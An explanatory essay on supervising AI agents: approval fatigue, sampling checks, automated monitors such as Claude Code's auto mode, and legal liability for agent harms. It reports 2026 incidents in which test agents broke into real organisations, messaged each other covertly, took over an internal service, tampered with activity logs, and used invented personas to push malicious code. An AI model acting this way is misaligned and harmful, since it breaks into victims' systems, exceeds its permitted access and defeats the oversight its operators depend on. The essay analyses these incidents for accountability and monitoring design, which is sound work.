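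The paper's evidence of lasting damage comes mainly from other kinds of automation. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their manual skills, and staff who use clinical software can tire of repeated alerts. Early research also found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay isn't the same as supervising an agent, and lower brain activity during an easier task does not necessarily mean lasting damage. To settle the question, researchers would need to test people before and after months of supervising agents.

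People may find it harder to learn how far to trust agents than they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. Agents are also changing quickly, so people have little time to learn how one version behaves before the next arrives.

Their remedies would suit the invoice office fairly well. The clerk could write down a decision before seeing the agent's, review finished batches instead of single steps, and process some invoices without AI each week. If the company tests the clerk with planted errors, it could offer a break when the clerk misses one. It could also track whether the clerk is approving faster and never disagreeing with the agent. But this tracking is workplace surveillance, and a manager might use the same figures to judge productivity.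 Some people also dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

### What users approve

Developers of agents can see how often people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tired of this could either run the agent in an isolated environment, which was safe but took work to set up, or turn off the prompts, which was unsafe in most situations.

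In the autonomy study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds, although at the start of 2026 about one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.)

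Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). This is plausible, but an interruption is not always a safety check. In 17% of interruptions, people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, someone may or may not have been watching attentively.

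Anthropic also looked at agents that its business customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because complex tasks have too many steps to approve. Only 0.8% of all actions seemed irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 6,000 actions a day would take 48 irreversible ones. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

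Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this does not prove that people were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People may have more reason to disagree with a plan because it comes before the work begins and concerns what they want.

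### Thirty-three hours of reading a day

Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and takes six actions on each, such as opening the file, searching for the supplier and sending the payment. If a clerk needs 20 seconds to read each action, reading all 6,000 would take more than 33 hours. The company would need more than four full-time clerks, working without breaks, to keep up.

It could instead check a random 5%, or 300 actions, in 1 hour and 40 minutes. If six of the day's actions are harmful, each has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all six stay out is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the sample includes at least one only about 26% of the time. If the clerk recognises 70% of the harmful actions she reads, like the benefits caseworker, her chance of finding any falls to about 19%.

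To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six harmful actions, she would have to read about 39% of all the actions, which would take 13 hours. Random checks are much better at revealing a persistent fault. If the agent takes six harmful actions every day, a 5% sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one within 20 working days, though the agent will have taken 120 by the end of that period.

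A targeted check would better protect individual payments. Perhaps 240 actions a day involve a new supplier, a changed account number or more than €10,000. The clerk could read all of them, including the packaging invoice, in 80 minutes. The check would miss six unauthorised handling charges of €15, so the company should still sample some of the remaining actions at random.

### Trust that the agent has to earn

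One response to such numbers is to supervise an agent closely at first and relax the supervision as it proves reliable. The scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities recommended this approach, so that developers don't grant autonomy by default. The Singapore government's framework for agents is similarly cautious. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it, organisations should decide which actions need human approval, allow for reviewers' fatigue and bias, and combine human oversight with automated monitoring. Its case studies start with low-risk systems and keep the riskiest actions away from the agent.

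The rarer errors must be, the more checks are needed. As a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 in *n*. After 3,000 flawless payments, the company could be fairly sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. At 1,000 payments a day, that could still mean nearly one bad payment a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the company would need to check 300,000 payments and find no errors, which would take 300 working days.

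This also assumes that the checkers catch every error and that nothing changes in the meantime. A new version of the model or a new type of fraud could make the old record a poor guide. If tired clerks compiled the record, it may reflect how well they checked more than how well the agent performed. The approach works better for errors that come to light by themselves, such as a payment that bounces, than for errors only a careful reader would find.

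### Oversight in advance

People can also give the agent more guidance before it starts. Baum and colleagues propose a "normative agenda" that includes advance rules, the agent's purpose, and the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.

One example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, either because the slot is taken or because the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, even though the leader cares about mentoring them. Neither approving the refusals one by one nor setting a rule for individual meetings would reveal this pattern.

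The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. It might delay invoices with untidy paperwork, which is sensible in each case but would mostly delay small suppliers who have no accounts department. An agenda could include the rule that small suppliers should not wait longer than large ones. Someone could then compare waiting times each week in a few minutes, without reading 6,000 actions.

Nobody can write a complete agenda in advance, and Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to. The leader may discover what she cares about only when she sees the pattern of refusals, and then revises the agenda. Regular inspection is therefore essential, but a busy manager can neglect it as easily as a tired clerk can click "approve" without checking. The agenda also works only if the agent responds to it. The most important limits are safer if they don't rely on the model's compliance. A bank account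 that rejects transfers above €10,000 enforces the limit however the model interprets its instructions.

### Machines that check machines

The last response is to have software do the routine checking. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for many users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. In "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions.

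To compare this with human review, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising agents, although part of the drop may be because hasty testers got through more prompts.

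The testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. Even so, the gap is very large. Adding human review to auto mode would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09%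 of the attacks even without auto mode's check, so this result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If a similar check worked equally well on invoices, the six harmful actions a day would fall to about three a week. Some of those could be large payments, and nobody would be looking for them.

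Automated checks also depend on being able to tell what an agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In the invoice office, the clerk might then see five unusual payments a day instead of thousands of routine steps, and she would have time to phone the packaging firm and ask whether it had changed banks.

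## From 2024: Who answers when an AI agent causes harm

Even a company that checks its agents well will miss some harmful actions, and the person harmed needs somebody to claim against. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, issued an early ruling on this issue in a passenger's case against Air Canada.

Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada turned down his application.

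Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) reports that the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

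The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee. If a clerk at a ticket desk misinforms a customer, the airline is usually liable for the clerk's mistake. Air Canada was in effect asking for more protection from liability for a chatbot's mistake than it would have had for a clerk's.

According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was wrong, the airline was careless in making it, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares.

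Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. He didn't need to know how the software worked, because the harmful act was a statement made to him and he could show it to the tribunal. The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 were in a much weaker position, and some did not know about the break-ins.

### Who noticed the agents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

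On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, which also found an OpenAI hostname. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and it needed Hugging Face's records to be reasonably sure. It told the public on 21 July.

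There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders shut down an internal service after finding that agents had taken control of it. Tests resumed two days later. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

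OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, their messages and the storage they had used. It investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike, while two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The company cancelled the test, stopped training the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to its weights.

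How far outsiders could check this is disputed. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. The records may also have gaps. The Indian Express quotes Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, as saying that about 20% of the agents tried to interfere with the logs of what they had done.

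Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.

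OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The government began its own investigation. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach.

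In at least one case, outsiders had their own good record of what agents had done. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. They published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

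OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, so few claimants could pay for even one day of such a review.

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the following day, they had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected anything. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows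 of a company's data.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It began telling the three organisations on the 27th and was still trying to reach one at the end of the month. It worked with Irregular, the firm that had supplied the test environments, and Irregular also began its own inquiry. Anthropic opened talks with METR about an outside review that would include every transcript. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers.

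Irregular's tests had also led an OpenAI model to break into a real website. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular paused the tests, notified those affected and continued its audit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was much quicker. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the harmful activity to 25–28 July. On the morning of the 28th, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Transcripts of the 122 runs revealed 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst, a model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it.

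AISI searched all the transcripts with software and had experts read them. It also told GitHub, which hosts the project, and planned a review by METR. It found no resulting harm but conceded that its alarm came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the tests. Three days is still the best result among these cases. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that developers and governments need better ways to monitor and shut down models under test.

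### Four routes to a responsible party

An injured party can try negligence, product liability, agency law or strict liability. Each requires different proof, and in these cases much of it was in the operator's files.

**Negligence** means causing foreseeable harm to someone to whom one owes a duty of care by failing to take reasonable care. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable developer would have halted the test on 27 June, or at least found out what the agents were doing before the test resumed on 7 July. OpenAI could reply that it fixed the fault it had found, and that the agents then got out by another route. A court would have to decide whether a more careful response would have prevented the break-in.

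Hugging Face's own records could show what the intruders did on its servers and contained a hostname pointing to OpenAI, but they could not show the May observation, the June alert or the decision to let the test continue. Without OpenAI's files, Hugging Face could perhaps prove that OpenAI's agents had hacked it, but not that anyone at OpenAI had been careless.

**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. American law distinguishes manufacturing mistakes, design faults and inadequate warnings. In AISI's incident, a suspicious member of the public opened the malicious code in an isolated environment. If a volunteer had instead opened it on an ordinary computer and lost family photographs, the volunteer might have sued Anthropic, as maker of the model, for a faulty design.

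Anthropic could say that AISI had switched off the model's filters against hacking and given it internet access, which no ordinary customer could do. The volunteer could answer that a model trained not to deceive people should not invent identities just because a filter is off. To settle this, a court would need the instructions and the model's reasoning. AISI admits that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using the internet in this way, and that some runs gave the agent the false impression that it could not solve the task within the rules. The public GitHub pages would show a malicious contribution from a stranger, but not these instructions or which company's model had written the contribution.

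**Agency law** binds a person or company (the principal) to what someone else (the agent) does on its behalf within the authority it gave. A related rule makes employers liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. Strictly, software is not a legal person and so cannot be an agent in this sense, but a court could treat it as the operator's tool or borrow the rules by analogy. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis goes further in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) and would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls it and benefits from it.

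The agent in the Medicare case was assigned to research medical spending. If a human researcher had broken into the portal to get the figures, Australia could argue that the employer was liable because the researcher was still trying to do the job. The employer would answer that breaking in was never part of the job. Both arguments depend on knowing what the task was. A log on the Australian server might record odd requests before dawn, but only OpenAI had the instruction that explained them.

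**Strict liability** requires no proof of carelessness. Courts apply it to a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for extending it to advanced AI. One of Anthropic's incidents shows why someone might want this. A Claude model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. Under strict liability, it would not matter whether the mistaken internet connection was Anthropic's fault or Irregular's.

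Existing law would probably not go that far. Under a test that many American lawyers use, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Stolen credentials are not physical harm, and Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

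The security company would also have had to find out whom to sue. It could perhaps have traced the package to the account that published it, but Claude had opened that account itself, using a free email service. A rule that removes the need to prove fault helps a claimant only if they can identify the defendant.

American courts let claimants demand relevant documents once a suit is under way, which would help Hugging Face more than it would help the security company. Victims who don't know they have a claim have the least evidence, and a duty to notify them promptly might help them more than any change in liability rules. The hundred-odd organisations OpenAI has contacted can now at least ask it for records.

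### The law in December 2026

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defence like Air Canada's. The section, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section does not make the company automatically liable. Claimants must still prove every element of their claim, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore narrows the responsibility gap without closing it, because a developer that can't plead that the agent acted alone can still plead that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

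Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, relied on the section when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the suit's central claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The suit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission. Barring the autonomy defence doesn't obviously establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its managers did not know about the break-in while it was happening, and a court would have to decide whether knowing that the agents were trying to hack something is enough.

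Hugging Face has worked with OpenAI on the breach and is not a party to the suit. LASST argues that it can sue under a state unfair competition law because it spent staff time and money dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. This argument may be a weak point in the suit. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

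Florida's attorney general has also sued. The state wants a court order barring the development of new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Neither suit is mainly about compensating the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

The European Union has instead revised its rules on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 expressly counts software as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. If an institute in Germany had run AISI's test on a model covered by the new rules, the volunteer could claim compensation for the photographs, because the directive covers the destruction of data not used for work.

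The volunteer would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refused, the court would have to presume that the product was defective. It would also have to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proving it excessively difficult and the volunteer had shown that it was likely. The manufacturer could rebut either presumption.

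These rules reduce the disadvantage of a claimant who has no logs, but they would only partly help here. The defendant has the duty to disclose, but in this example the institute that ran the test would have the transcripts, not the manufacturer. Anthropic might also argue that a special version for testers was never on the market. OpenAI could make this argument more strongly about its research model, which it never intended to release.

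Only natural persons, not companies, can claim under the directive, and financial loss alone is not enough without one of the kinds of damage it lists. It would therefore not help Hugging Face or a company whose invoice agent paid €4,800 to a forger, although the second company might have a claim under its contract with the software firm.

In 2022 the European Commission had proposed a separate directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims therefore remain subject to each country's own law.

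Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the withdrawn right to evidence would not have covered many of them and its loss may matter less. They also argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the firm that makes a model, the firm that builds a product from it and the business that uses the product. A claimant may have to sue all three to find out which has the relevant log.

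### The moral crumple zone

When the evidence is split among several companies, it is tempting to blame the person whose role is easiest to see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

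One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators reasonably took this to mean it was shut. They did make mistakes, but calling the accident "human error" directs attention to them and away from whoever designed the panel.

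A more recent case only partly fits the description. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that monitoring a self-driving car causes. The company had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

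She had some control, because she could have looked at the road. But her job was the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about, and Uber chose the job, the shift and the number of people in the car. A fair verdict would have considered these choices as well as her phone use.

The people closest to the Hugging Face case were the staff on call on 27 June, who could recommend stopping the test. They seem to have lacked knowledge that another team had gained a month earlier and that the company had not arranged to pass on to them. OpenAI's published account discusses the company's procedures. If OpenAI had instead dismissed the staff and declared the matter closed, it would have been a good example of Elish's complaint.

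Anthropic says it follows a "blameless" approach, in which investigators look for faults in the system rather than a culprit, and that it is making repairs as if it alone were responsible. The blameless approach encourages employees to report mistakes, but outsiders are entitled to ask for more, because an organisation that blames no individual must still pay for the damage if it is to be accountable.

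The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's incident had even less control and no say in the test. If the invented reviewers had succeeded, the project's users would probably have blamed the person who approved the change. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

California's section 1714.46 may make companies more tempted to blame the employee who approved an agent's action. They can no longer blame the software, but they can still argue that a person shares the fault. Courts could guard against this by asking what the employee could see, how long the employee had to decide, and who set those conditions. They would need the operator's logs to answer these questions.

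### Legal status for agents

Some lawyers would rather make the agent itself answer for the harm. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons, although nobody thinks they have minds, because it is convenient for them to own things, sign contracts and be sued.

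An agent with legal status could have its own money, provided by its operator or an insurer. Anyone it harmed could then claim from that fund without first proving whether the developer, the supplier of the test or the user was at fault. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel and colleagues propose a special kind of company through which AI agents would act. This would also address the problem of identifying which agent did something. According to Arora, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and a claimant could not realistically sue 700 copies of a program that have already stopped running.

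More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea in 2018. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had argued in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons as shields against liability. For example, an operator might give its agent legal status and €10,000. If the agent caused €2 million of damage and were the only party liable, its victims would recover half a cent for every euro they lost. The operator would keep what it had earned from the agent and could start another.

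Company law has the same weakness but has some remedies. Directors can be personally liable for their own wrongs, and courts occasionally make owners pay when those owners have abused the company form. A program has no career, savings or liberty to lose, which is also a problem for Schuppli's plan to prosecute algorithms.

Supporters could meet the objection by requiring the agent to carry enough insurance and its operator to pay whatever the insurance does not cover. That would protect victims well, but lawmakers can already impose both duties on the operator, much as they make car owners insure their cars without treating the cars as persons. Legal status might still help to organise the claims, provided that the operator remains liable, because the victim's compensation depends on that liability.

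The Parliament reversed its position in 2020, stating that AI systems have no legal personality and that there was no need to give them one. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person in 2024, Moffatt would have won his case against a defendant with no money to pay him.
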